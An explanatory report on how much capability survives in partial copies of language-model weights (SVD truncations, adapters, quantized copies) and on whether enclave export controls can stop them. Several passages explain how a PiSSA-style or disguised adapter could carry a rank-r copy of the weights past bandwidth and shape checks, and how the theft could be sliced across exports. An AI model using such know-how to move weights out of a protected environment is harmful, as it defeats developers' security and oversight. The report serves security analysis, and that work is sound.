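# How much capability survives in low-rank or partial copies of language model weights

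## What a partial copy of a model's weights is and how its value is measured

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Nearly everything it can do comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Someone who has all the weights can run the model, retrain it and pass it on, so the developers of closed models guard them. A partial leak, in which an outsider has some but not all of the information in the weights, could be close to worthless, or it could save the outsider much of the cost of training a comparable model. The size of the leaked file alone does not determine its value.

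Developers, government institutes and vendors have begun to try out enclaves, protected computing environments where outside researchers can work with a model but can take out only approved files. A researcher might reasonably ask to take out an adapter, which has the same mathematical form as a compressed copy of the model.

### Weight matrices and layers

Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector of d numbers and pass these vectors through a stack of identically shaped layers. Each layer has an attention part, which uses information from other tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward part, which processes each vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received. Most of the computation is multiplication by weight matrices. A matrix W with m rows and n columns turns an input x of n numbers into an output Wx of m numbers.

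*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard design, in which each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part has four d by d matrices (query, key, value and output). The feed-forward part has two matrices, which widen the vector from d to 4d numbers and narrow it again. Each layer therefore has 12d² weights. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model used in the paper's largest tests, has d = 12,288 and 96 layers, so its layer matrices hold about 174 billion of its 175 billion weights.

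Most of the remaining weights are in the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. It makes up a larger share of small models. In BERT, an early transformer with 109.5 million parameters, it accounts for 21.3% of the total (Hsu, Hua and colleagues, 2022, *Language Model Compression with Weighted Low-Rank Factorization*). Leaked layers without the embedding table cannot take in text until somebody supplies a replacement.

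### Singular values, truncation and the storage rule

The singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₗuₗvₗᵀ, where l is the smaller of m and n.

Each v is a direction in the input space, and each u is a direction in the output space. All have length one, the v's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u's. The singular values σ are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. For an input x, each term multiplies the component of x along v by σ and outputs a vector of that size along u.

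Truncation keeps the r terms with the largest singular values and drops the others. No other matrix of rank r is closer to W in total squared error. This error measures how much the matrix's entries change, which doesn't show how much capability the model loses. Hsu and colleagues found that the size of a singular value is a poor guide to its importance.

A rank-r copy of an m by n matrix saves space because it is stored as two smaller matrices instead of being written out in full. The first is m by r, and its columns are the r vectors u, each multiplied by its σ. The second is r by n, and its rows are the matching v's. Together they contain r(m + n) numbers, compared with mn in the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 numbers, a rank-16 copy has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, or 0.78% as many.

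| Rank kept (4,096 by 4,096 matrix) | Numbers stored | Share removed | Bits per original parameter, at 16 bits a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 131,072 | 99.2% | 0.125 |
| 128 | 1,048,576 | 93.75% | 1 |
| 512 | 4,194,304 | 75% | 4 |
| 1,024 | 8,388,608 | 50% | 8 |
| 1,638 | 13,418,496 | 20% | 12.8 |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 0% | 16 |

Above rank 2,048 the two thin matrices together are larger than the original, so factoring saves nothing, although half of the singular values are still missing at that point. The general break-even rank is mn/(m + n). For a feed-forward matrix of 4,096 by 16,384 it lies at about 3,277, or 80% of full rank. (A cleverer encoding could exploit the fact that the singular vectors are perpendicular and get by with r(m + n − r) numbers. At rank 16 that would save 256 numbers, so it hardly matters for thin copies.)

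Compression figures in the literature are easy to misread. Keeping 30% of the singular values of a square matrix removes only about 40% of its parameters, not 70%, as Hsu and colleagues point out. *SVD-Surgeon* (Safari and Hutter, 2026) defines the compression ratio of an m × n matrix stored at rank r as 1 − r(m + n)/mn, which is the fraction of the original parameters removed. Other papers use the same term for the fraction that remains.

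### Adapters, and what could leave an enclave inside one

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Plain fine-tuning changes every weight, so each fine-tuned version is as large as the original. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), introduced by Hu and colleagues, leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside it, B (m × r) and A (r × n), which together form the adapter. The layer then computes Wx + BAx. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect. The adapter for each matrix again contains r(m + n) numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 in its worked example. By adapting only GPT-3's query and value matrices, at rank 4, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB.

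A researcher who has fine-tuned a model inside an enclave would naturally want to take the resulting small file home. Enclaves commonly use processors with built-in keys, which encrypt data leaving the chip and isolate the protected process from other code on the machine, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In a trial that *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used an enclave set up by a third party, OpenMined. The enclave held both Anthropic's model and a secret biology dataset, and it produced certificates proving that it had run only the evaluation code both sides had approved.

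An evaluation like that sends out scores, but research that alters the model, which access schemes do allow, produces weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) places fine-tuning on custom data at the middle of three levels of outside access, below full visibility of the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists fine-tuning among the operations that belong inside a weight enclave and limits outbound bandwidth. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post from the enclave vendor Tinfoil, describes controls that restrict and monitor outgoing data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved the question of whether enclave hardware could allow near-complete access while protecting the developer's commercial and safety interests.

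These controls work poorly on adapters. A bandwidth limit that would delay the transfer of 350 GB of weights for a long time would barely delay a 35 MB adapter. Inspectors also can't distinguish an adapter from a rank-r copy of W by checking matrix shapes, because both consist of an m by r matrix and an r by n matrix and differ only in the values they contain.

An ordinary adapter appears to reveal very little of the base model's weights. Hu and colleagues measured the query matrix of GPT-3's 48th layer, whose overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 61.95. Its size was 21.67 along its own four leading singular directions, 0.32 along the directions of a trained rank-4 adapter, and 0.02 along random directions. In squared terms, the leading directions carry about 12% of the matrix and the adapter's directions about 0.003%. At rank 64 the shares are 37% and 0.09%.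 The adapter had learned to amplify directions that the base model contains but does not emphasise. The adapter file does not contain even the 0.003% measured at rank 4, because it gives a few directions and the adapter's own strengths along them, not the base matrix's effect along them. These numbers describe one matrix in one model, but the gap at rank 4 is a factor of more than 4,000, so other adapters would have to behave very differently to change the conclusion.

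That conclusion depends on the adapter starting from zero. *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) uses the singular value decomposition of W to split it into a principal part, made of the r largest singular values and their vectors, and a residual made of the rest. The adapter starts as the principal part instead of zero. B₀ contains the leading u's and A₀ the leading v's, each scaled by the square root of its singular value, so B₀A₀ equals the rank-r approximation of W. Training then changes B₀ and A₀ to B₁ and A₁ while the residual stays fixed.

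A researcher could ask for PiSSA in good faith. Mistral-7B scored 72.86% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after fine-tuning with PiSSA, and 67.70% after fine-tuning with LoRA, using the same number of trainable parameters. PiSSA's setup takes seconds with a fast approximate decomposition.

What leaves the enclave then depends on the file format. If the file holds B₁ and A₁, it holds a rank-r copy of W that fine-tuning has shifted, probably not far. Meng and colleagues advise against sharing that form, for reasons of convenience: the recipient would have to decompose the original model again in order to use it. They recommend converting the result into an ordinary LoRA adapter, which must contain only the change in the weights:

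B₁A₁ − B₀A₀ = [B₁ B₀] × [A₁ stacked on −A₀].

This adapter has rank 2r and is the worse choice for anyone worried about leaks. Half of its columns are B₀ and half of its rows are A₀ with the sign reversed, so anyone who has the file can recover the exact rank-r approximation of W without access to the base model.

An enclave operator could close this hole by multiplying the factors together and factoring the product again, because the two large terms then mostly cancel. The new factors would still span the leading singular directions of W, mixed with about as many others, but in general they would no longer give the singular values. Since the operator holds W, it could also measure how much of W lies along the adapter's directions, as Hu and colleagues did, and a PiSSA adapter would be obvious. Someone trying to smuggle weights who can write arbitrary numbers into the file would disguise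 them better than a PiSSA adapter does.

Meng and colleagues also tried starting adapters from the middle and the smallest singular values. These adapters trained less well, but a series of them could export W one slice at a time, so the amount copied isn't limited to what fits in a single export.

### Three kinds of partial copy

Someone could export a low-rank part of every weight matrix in an adapter. This kind of copy contains a little of every layer. If it also includes the embedding table, the holder can run it immediately, though the output may be nonsense.

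Another kind of partial copy contains the complete matrices for some of the layers. Each of these layers works exactly as it did in the original, but the others are missing, so the holder must either connect the remaining layers directly or fill the gaps with new weights and train those. For a model of GPT-3's shape, storing one complete layer out of 96 takes as many numbers as storing a rank-85 approximation of every matrix in the model.

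A coarse copy has all the weights at very low precision. Quantization, the usual way of making one, divides the range of values in a matrix into regions and replaces every number in a region with a single value. Four bits allow 16 such values. The natural unit for measuring a coarse copy is bits per parameter, which is the size of the copy in bits divided by the number of parameters in the original. "Share removed" doesn't work here because no parameter is missing. Bits per parameter also lets us compare different kinds of copy. A four-bit copy of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes the same space as a rank-512 copy at 16 bits, and a complete copy of half the layers comes to about 8 bits per parameter.

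A model is still usable when most of its weights are stored at four bits. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-70B in this form and got 86.05% on GSM8K with PiSSA and 81.73% with a LoRA-type adapter. They give no full-precision figure for that model, so the loss from quantization is unknown. A copy can also combine low-rank and quantized parts. In the PiSSA version of that experiment, they kept the part of the weights with the largest singular values at high precision and quantized only the residual to four bits, which reduced the quantization error by roughly 20% on average in the LLaMA models they tested.

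### Measuring what a copy is worth

Perplexity is the measure that takes the least compute. It is e raised to the power of the model's average loss on a test text, where the loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Safari and Hutter report a perplexity of 10.86 for the intact OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rose to 21.22 when SVD-LLM, an existing truncation method, removed half of the parameters, and to 6,778 when it removed 80%. Guessing uniformly over OPT's vocabulary would give about 50,000, so the copy with 80% removed keeps some predictive ability, but probably less than a table of word frequencies would provide.

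Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which exaggerates some differences. The losses for those three results are 2.39, 3.05 and 8.82. Perplexity is also unreliable for comparing model families. LLaMA-2-7B scores 5.47 on the same text, but it splits text into different tokens than OPT does, which may explain part of the gap. More seriously, perplexity averages over all tokens, many of which are easy to predict. A copy could lose the ability to carry through a long calculation and still predict commas and common phrases about as well as before. A copy's perplexity can also make it look better than it is if its makers tuned the compression on text that resembles the test.

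Accuracy on multiple-choice questions comes closer to what people mean by capability, but it has a floor above zero. With four options, random guessing gets 25%. A sensible figure for what survives is therefore

(copy's accuracy − chance) / (intact model's accuracy − chance).

Correcting for chance can change the result a lot. Hsu and colleagues truncated a BERT model to a third of its ranks, which removed 39% of its parameters. On MNLI, a test with three possible labels, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 35.6%. Chance accuracy is about 33.3%, so the truncated model kept only 4% of the original's performance above chance, whereas dividing the raw scores gives 42%. A low score does not always mean that nothing is left, because on QNLI, which has two labels, the truncated model scored 37.2%, and reversing all its answers would have given 62.8%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

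Even the corrected figure does not measure skills that need more than picking from listed answers. A copy may rank the right answer first and still be unable to write a working program or a coherent page.

Perplexity and accuracy measured right after the damage don't show how well the copy could perform with more training. When Hsu and colleagues gave the same truncated BERT three more passes through the MNLI training data, its accuracy recovered to 82.8%, or 96% on the corrected scale. We can't tell from this score alone whether the truncated model had kept nearly everything or whether most of the recovery came from the training examples, in which case a much poorer starting point would have been enough.

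To separate the copy's contribution from that of the retraining, we need a scratch baseline, which is a model of the same shape trained from random weights on the same data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline needs 100 billion training tokens to reach a certain loss, and the partial copy reaches the same loss after retraining on 30 billion. The copy was then worth 70 billion tokens. The cost of training a given model grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so this value can be converted into money, unlike the other two measures.

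The measured saving depends heavily on the target loss. A fragment may save much of the training needed to reach a mediocre model but almost none of the training needed to reach a good one, so a saving measured at one target is weak evidence of the fragment's overall value. The saving also depends on what "the same shape" means. A rank-16 copy that stays in low-rank form should be compared with a small model, while one used to initialize full-size matrices should be compared with a large model. In either case, a badly tuned baseline makes the fragment look more valuable than it is.

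The baseline also assumes that an outsider's only alternative is to start from random weights. If they can download a free model of similar ability and start from that instead, the fragment may save them few tokens or none.

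## What the singular values of weight matrices reveal about where capability sits

Anyone who holds a weight matrix can compute its singular values without running the model on any text. This takes far less compute than the training run that a scratch baseline requires. The singular values give some indication of which part of the matrix carries the capability, though less than the mathematics of truncation seems to imply. If they showed this fully, an enclave operator could judge a leak by comparing the exported file with the original weights.

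The mathematics is the Eckart–Young theorem, which is the reason why no matrix of rank r is closer to W than its truncation Wᵣ. If ‖M‖² stands for the squared norm of a matrix M, the sum of its squared entries, the squared distance between W and Wᵣ is

‖W − Wᵣ‖² = σᵣ₊₁² + … + σₗ².

The proof uses the fact that, for any rank-r matrix B, the i-th singular value of W − B is at least the (i + r)-th singular value of W. Squaring and adding these lower bounds gives the sum above, and truncation reaches it exactly. Since ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared singular values, the rank-r truncation keeps a share (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)/‖W‖² of the squared norm.

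### Closeness in weights and closeness in behaviour

The theorem weights all input directions equally, but a layer's real inputs are not spread evenly across them. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. Its rank-1 truncation has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0) and keeps 90% of the squared norm. If the layer only receives the inputs (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1), equally often, the original outputs are (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, 1), each with squared length 1.09. The truncated matrix outputs (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0), which loses 92% of that squared length. The rank-1 matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), which drops the larger singular value instead, keeps only 10% of W's squared norm but 92% of the output's squared length.

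Real layers could easily be in this position, because their inputs are heavily concentrated in some directions. *Lillama* (2024), a compression method, is based on the observation that the vectors passing through a transformer are closer to low rank than the weights are. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports the same difference and attributes the large errors of plain truncation to the high rank of the weights.

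Recent compression methods therefore minimise the error in the layer's output. They look for the rank-r matrix W′ that minimises ‖WX − W′X‖², where W is the layer's weight matrix and the columns of X are the input vectors the layer receives while the model reads some calibration data.

1. Write D = W − W′. Then ‖DX‖² is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of D(XXᵀ)Dᵀ. The data enter only through XXᵀ, the Gram matrix, which has n rows and n columns however long the calibration text is.
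2. Factor the Gram matrix as XXᵀ = SSᵀ. The error becomes ‖DS‖² = ‖WS − W′S‖².
3. If S has an inverse, W′S can be any matrix of rank r, so the Eckart–Young theorem applies to WS. The best choice for W′S is the truncation (WS)ᵣ.
4. Map back: W′ = (WS)ᵣS⁻¹.

The smallest possible output error is then the sum of the squared singular values dropped from WS. The rescaling is called "whitening" because the rescaled inputs, S⁻¹X, are uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction. In the example, the Gram matrix divided by the number of inputs has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so S has 0.1 and 1 on its diagonal. WS then has singular values 0.3 and 1, which reverses their earlier order, so truncation drops the 0.3. Mapping the result back gives the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

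In theory, any S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ works. SVD-LLM computes a triangular S by Cholesky decomposition (*Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, 2026), but this breaks down when the calibration inputs leave some direction unused. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) instead builds S from the singular value decomposition of XXᵀ. On one matrix from LLaMA-3 8B, with 60% of the parameters removed, this method reached the theoretical minimum of 3.52 (in normalised units), while the Cholesky version reached 5.98. On a second matrix, the Cholesky version failed with an error.

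Simpler corrections are partly effective. ASVD multiplies each input coordinate by a power of its average size before decomposing, but this ignores correlations between coordinates. Hsu and colleagues weighted the rows of W by squared gradients, which measure how strongly the task loss responds to each weight. Their factors approximated W no better than plain truncation did, yet the compressed models' accuracy stayed much closer to the original's.

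W′ still splits into two thin matrices of the same sizes as before, so the correction takes no extra space, and a leaked file of a given size can hold a better copy than the leading singular vectors would provide. Making that copy requires the full W and the Gram matrix, which a researcher inside an enclave could compute if the access terms include the model's internal activations. The recipient of a plain truncation can't apply the correction afterwards, because the terms it would have kept are gone. A PiSSA adapter starts from the plain decomposition, so it is probably a poorer copy than a deliberate smuggler would make at the same rank.

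Even exactly minimizing a layer's output error doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour is preserved, because the objective weights all errors in that output equally, while the rest of the model is more sensitive to some than to others. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examines the last step, where the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token. Per unit of squared length, a change along the smallest singular directions moves the scores least. But the Fisher term, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are, is lowest in the middle of the spectrum, and at both ends it is higher than for random directions.

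### How much squared norm a given rank keeps

Developers usually fill the weight matrices with independent random numbers before training starts, so a random matrix is the natural standard of comparison. Its singular values follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Take a large m by n matrix, with m no larger than n, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its singular values ν lie between two edges,

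ν₋ = s√n(1 − √(m/n)) and ν₊ = s√n(1 + √(m/n)),

and inside them their density is

P(ν) = (n/m) × √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π s² n ν).

For a square matrix, the lower edge is zero, so some singular values are close to zero even before training. For a 4,096 by 16,384 feed-forward matrix, the edges are 0.5 and 1.5 times s√n, so a singular value near zero would be surprising.

Integrating this density gives the share of squared norm that a rank-r copy keeps when nothing has been learned:

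| Rank | Numbers stored, as a share of the original | Squared norm kept, random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| 128 | 6.3% | 11% |
| 256 | 12.5% | 21% |

Trained matrices exceed these random-matrix figures at the top of the spectrum, in some cases by a lot. Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 query matrix, which is 12,288 wide, keeps 12% at rank 4 and 37% at rank 64. A random matrix of that width would keep 0.13% and 2%.

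Further down the spectrum, trained matrices differ little from random ones. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracks the number of singular values that hold 99% of the squared norm in a model's attention matrices. It falls only from 590–592 at the start of training to 550–575 by step 30,000. In theory, a random square matrix needs 77% of its singular values to reach 99%, or 592 for a width of 768, which matches the starting count.

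*VeFA* (2025), which proposes a fine-tuning method, reports that roughly the top two-thirds of directions hold over 99% of the squared norm in RoBERTa-base, GPT-2 Medium and the image-and-text model CLIP. It calls these spectra concentrated and treats the remaining third as close to noise. The concentration is modest, since a random matrix needs 77% of its directions to reach 99%, and two-thirds is still hundreds of directions per matrix.

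The most detailed figures between ranks 8 and 256 are for single attention heads. Each attention layer has many heads, and each head has its own small query and key matrices, whose product determines which earlier tokens the head draws on. That product has rank at most 64 or 128, depending on the model. In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) computed the spectrum of this product for every head in five models. The table gives the median share of squared norm kept.

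| Rank kept per head | GPT-2 (maximum 64) | LLaMA-3.2-1B (maximum 64) | LLaMA-3.2-3B (maximum 128) | Qwen-2.5-3B (maximum 128) | Mistral-7B (maximum 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 42% | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| 20 | 53% | 66% | 42% | 45% | 47% |
| 40 | 81% | 92% | 66% | 70% | 72% |
| Rank needed for 90% | 49 | 38 | 75 | 70 | 66 |

Lee describes these spectra as flat and concludes that no fixed low-rank version of the weights can work. The spectra do decay slowly, but "flat" is an overstatement. If the singular values were equal, 40 out of 128 would hold 31%, and the measured shares are more than twice that. However, the table makes a low-rank copy of the whole matrix look better than it is. Mistral-7B has 32 heads in a layer, so rank 40 in every head can take up to 1,280 directions of the layer's query matrix, while a rank-16 adapter has only half a direction per head.

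Lee also measured the attention scores that the heads produce on 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin and three other texts. In the models with 128 dimensions per head, 10 or 11 components held 90% of the variation in these scores, compared with 66 to 75 for the weights. According to Lee, the few directions that the heads use change with every passage. This limits how much whitening can help, because the Gram matrix adds up all the passages in the calibration data, and a copy that has to work on varied text needs the directions for all of them.

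*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) truncates the learned part of every matrix in the body of small transformers, leaving the output layers intact. At rank 50, the copies kept about 88% of the squared norm but performed at chance. Performance began to recover around rank 80 to 100. At rank 64, the baseline model's accuracy varied between 3.5% and 67%, depending on how strongly training had penalised large weights. These networks are much smaller than language models and learned narrower skills, so the thresholds won't carry over. But the result shows that a copy can keep most of the norm without keeping most of the ability.

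### Where trained spectra depart from random ones

Under a common reading of the random-matrix comparison, singular values above the upper edge are signal and the rest are noise. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a version of this reading to activations. If it held for weights, a partial copy that kept only the singular values above the edge would contain everything learned in training.

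*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) tested the idea on the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Query matrices departed clearly from the random curve, with many values above the upper edge, while attention-output matrices stayed close to it. The GPT-3 figures come from a query matrix, so they may well be near the high end for that model. Surprisingly, some feed-forward matrices also had singular values below the lower edge, where a random matrix has none.

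To test whether these small outliers were related to language, Staats and colleagues collected the inputs to each layer and computed the directions along which those inputs vary. For each right singular vector of the weight matrix, they then took the largest dot product with any of those directions. In the up-projection of BERT's block 10, the matrix that widens the vector, this overlap exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and was considerably lower in between. The best match among 768 random directions in 768 dimensions would be around 0.12. So in real models, as in the two-by-two example, the data can have a strong component along a direction with a small singular value.

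Staats and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the matrix. In a square matrix, many directions start with singular values near zero, and most of them stay negligible. In a rectangular one, every direction starts with a sizeable value, so training can change a direction's relative importance by shrinking its value as well as by increasing it. A small singular value may therefore mean that the matrix has learned to pass on only a little of some common input, whereas a truncated copy would pass on none. In Pythia, the overlap at the large singular values was present after 1,000 training updates, while the overlap at the small ones came late in training.

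Staats and colleagues then removed parts of the spectrum from Pythia. They sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of one type (all the query matrices, say), and measured the rise in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage for every type. For query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank steadily down the spectrum. For the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle did. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. The 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports more generally that zeroing the singular values that depart from the random curve, including small ones, raises perplexity far more than zeroing values from the bulk.

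Fine-tuned models seem to depend even more on the smallest singular values. Hsu and colleagues removed one tenth of the singular values at a time from every layer of a BERT model trained to rate how similar two sentences are. Removing the smallest tenth hurt performance about as much as removing the second-largest tenth. Staats and colleagues found a similar effect in BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the smallest tenth after fine-tuning, but stayed within the variation between five runs when they removed it before fine-tuning.

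They conclude that small singular values become important during fine-tuning. But they don't rule out another explanation, which is that fine-tuning can repair the damage if the values are removed beforehand but not if they are removed afterward. The Pythia result also suggests that some small values matter before any fine-tuning. The practical consequences for someone with a partial copy are similar under both explanations. Losing the small values does little harm on a new task if the holder is going to train on it anyway, but it may do a lot of harm to the abilities that the developer's own fine-tuning added.

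A network can depend on the bulk even when it looks random. Staats and colleagues also trained two image classifiers of the same shape, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. From those two layers in each network, they then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total. The normal network's accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50%, while the frozen one's fell from 46% to random guessing, even though the layers they had cut contained nothing learned. Its later layers had adapted to those particular random numbers. A thief who copies only the outliers of a language model and fills in the rest with fresh random numbers might run into the same problem, at least in the matrices that training changed least.

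All these removal experiments show which parts a working model needs, but judging the value of a partial leak requires knowing how well the leaked part works without the rest. The extreme case is a single "super weight" that Apple researchers found in Llama-7B. Altering such a weight can multiply perplexity by a thousand and reduce accuracy to guessing, yet the number would be worth little on its own. Removing the largest tenth of the singular values from BERT likewise left accuracy near chance, but we can't infer from this how well a model would run on that tenth alone.

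### Predicting the damage from spectra

The singular values of a weight matrix W limit how much of its squared norm a low-rank copy can keep. The stable rank of W is ‖W‖²/σ₁², where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm and σ₁ is the largest singular value. A rank-r copy keeps r singular values, none larger than σ₁, so it keeps at most a fraction r/(stable rank) of the squared norm. If the stable rank is 200, a rank-16 copy keeps at most 8%.

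The limit is often too loose to help. In the GPT-3 query matrix, the four largest squared singular values average about 3% of the total, so the stable rank is at most 33 and the formula would allow a rank-64 copy to keep everything, but such a copy actually kept 37%. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) raises the same problem, that one dominant singular value can hide many active directions. It favors the effective rank, which is e raised to the power of −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. The effective rank equals the full rank when all the singular values are equal, and falls to 1 when only one is non-zero. In a LLaMA-type model with 257 million parameters, it predicted roughly how far the matrices could be truncated in practice. But that model was trained with a penalty designed to make its matrices low-rank, so the threshold may be less clear in ordinary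 models.

Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, ran the broadest test, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 270 million to 27 billion. Xu compressed the models with four truncation methods and tried about sixty formulas for predicting the loss of accuracy. To score a formula, Xu predicted each case from all the others and correlated the predictions with the results. For ASVD, a formula based on the stable rank and the share of parameters kept reached a correlation of 0.89 on attention matrices, and the best formula for feed-forward matrices reached 0.84. For plain truncation, the best formula across all cases reached only 0.28, and it used the share of parameters kept but no spectral quantity.

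Plain truncation is more predictable in narrower comparisons. When attention and feed-forward matrices were both compressed and each accuracy test was considered separately, the best formulas reached correlations of 0.91 to 0.95. Luck probably inflates these figures somewhat, because they come from the best of sixty formulas. Xu's explanation is less convincing than the correlations. It treats the formula as the amount of compression multiplied by the matrix's resistance to it, but Xu defines the first factor as the share of parameters kept, which falls as compression increases. Perplexity was harder to predict than accuracy. Across all cases, no formula for any of the four methods had a correlation above 0.093.

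Squared norm is also a poor guide to which matrices should get the most space. *Swift-SVD* (2026) warns that dividing a fixed amount of space so as to minimise the total squared error over all layers gives too low a rank to layers whose singular values are small overall, because the layers with large ones dominate the total. *Matrix Compression via Randomized Low Rank and Low Precision Factorization* (2023), which compressed LLaMA's weights, likewise cautions that a low squared error does not directly indicate performance on a task.

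An enclave operator can detect a PiSSA adapter by measuring how much of the weight matrix W lies along the adapter's directions, but can't use that measurement to set a safe limit. Finding out what a low-rank copy of a language model can do requires truncating all of its matrices together and running the result.

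## Truncating every weight matrix without retraining

In June 2026, Safari and Hutter cut the layer matrices of four open models to low rank without retraining. They removed 20% to 80% of the parameters with SVD-LLM, which whitens each matrix before truncating it, and skipped its optional fine-tuning step. They then repeated the measurements with their own correction, SVD-Surgeon, which adjusts the singular values that remain after the cut. The table shows WikiText-2 perplexity for the two largest models they tested, along with the rank each cut leaves in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

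| Share removed | Rank left | OPT-6.7B, SVD-LLM | OPT-6.7B, corrected | LLaMA-2-7B, SVD-LLM | LLaMA-2-7B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,096 | 10.86 | – | 5.47 | – |
| 20% | 1,638 | 12.05 | 12.01 | 8.38 | 8.20 |
| 40% | 1,229 | 15.27 | 14.22 | 16.15 | 15.59 |
| 50% | 1,024 | 21.22 | 16.90 | 33.28 | 31.14 |
| 60% | 819 | 53.23 | 23.39 | 89.97 | 82.50 |
| 70% | 614 | 944.57 | 46.36 | 253.40 | 232.76 |
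| 80% | 410 | 6,777.57 | 279.88 | 570.44 | 531.62 |

OPT-6.7B degrades little under a mild cut but collapses under a larger one. Removing 20% raises its perplexity by about a tenth and removing half roughly doubles it, but between 60% and 70% its perplexity jumps from 53 to 945. LLaMA-2-7B degrades sooner, with perplexity up by half at 20% removed and six times the original at 50%. With 80% removed, neither model is usable without retraining, although LLaMA-2-7B has the lower perplexity.

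### Correcting the singular values that remain

The model's loss depends on all the singular values together, so once truncation removes some, the old values of the rest are no longer the best choice. SVD-Surgeon computes better ones using Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from the early 1990s.

1. Near the end of training, the gradient of the loss is close to zero. A small change δ in the singular values of one matrix therefore raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. H is a square matrix with one row and one column per singular value, and its entry Hₚq measures how changes to σₚ and σq interact.
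2. To estimate H, run calibration text through the model and compute the gradient G of the loss with respect to the weight matrix. The diagonal of UᵀGV, where the columns of U and V are the matrix's u's and v's, then gives the gradient for each singular value. Averaging the products of these gradients over many samples gives H.
3. Let C stand for the values to cut and S for the values to keep. The cut changes σ_C by −σ_C. The change in σ_S that keeps the loss lowest is H_SS⁻¹H_SCσ_C, where H_SS and H_SC are the blocks of H for those values.

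For example, suppose a matrix has singular values 3 and 1, with H₁₁ = 2, H₂₂ = 1 and H₁₂ = 1. Dropping the smaller value raises the loss by 0.5. Using the formula to raise the larger value by (1/2) × 1, from 3 to 3.5, halves that increase to 0.25. If H₁₂ were zero, no adjustment of the larger value could reduce the increase.

The corrected copy takes up the same space as the uncorrected one, because the directions stay the same and only their strengths change. On OPT-6.7B, the corrected copy with 60% removed is nearly as good as the uncorrected copy with 50% removed. With 80% removed, the correction lowers perplexity from 6,778 to 280, but still leaves a loss of 5.63, more than twice the intact model's. Safari and Hutter also tried using H to choose which values to cut, but most of the improvement came from adjusting the kept ones.

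The correction barely helps LLaMA-2-7B. The full correction probably didn't work on this model, since Safari and Hutter multiply the computed change by a hand-picked factor of 0.1, compared with 1 for the OPT models. The formula assumes small changes to a model near its optimum, and removing most of a matrix is a large change, so the correction's success on OPT is perhaps more surprising than its failure on LLaMA.

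Someone smuggling out a corrected copy would have to compute the correction inside the enclave, because it requires gradients from the full model. For LLaMA-2-7B, Safari and Hutter used 32,768 calibration samples at about 7.6 seconds each, or roughly 69 hours on one H200 GPU.

### What happens to accuracy

Safari and Hutter measured only perplexity. The most useful results on accuracy after heavy truncation come from *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity* (Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a truncation method called Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD.

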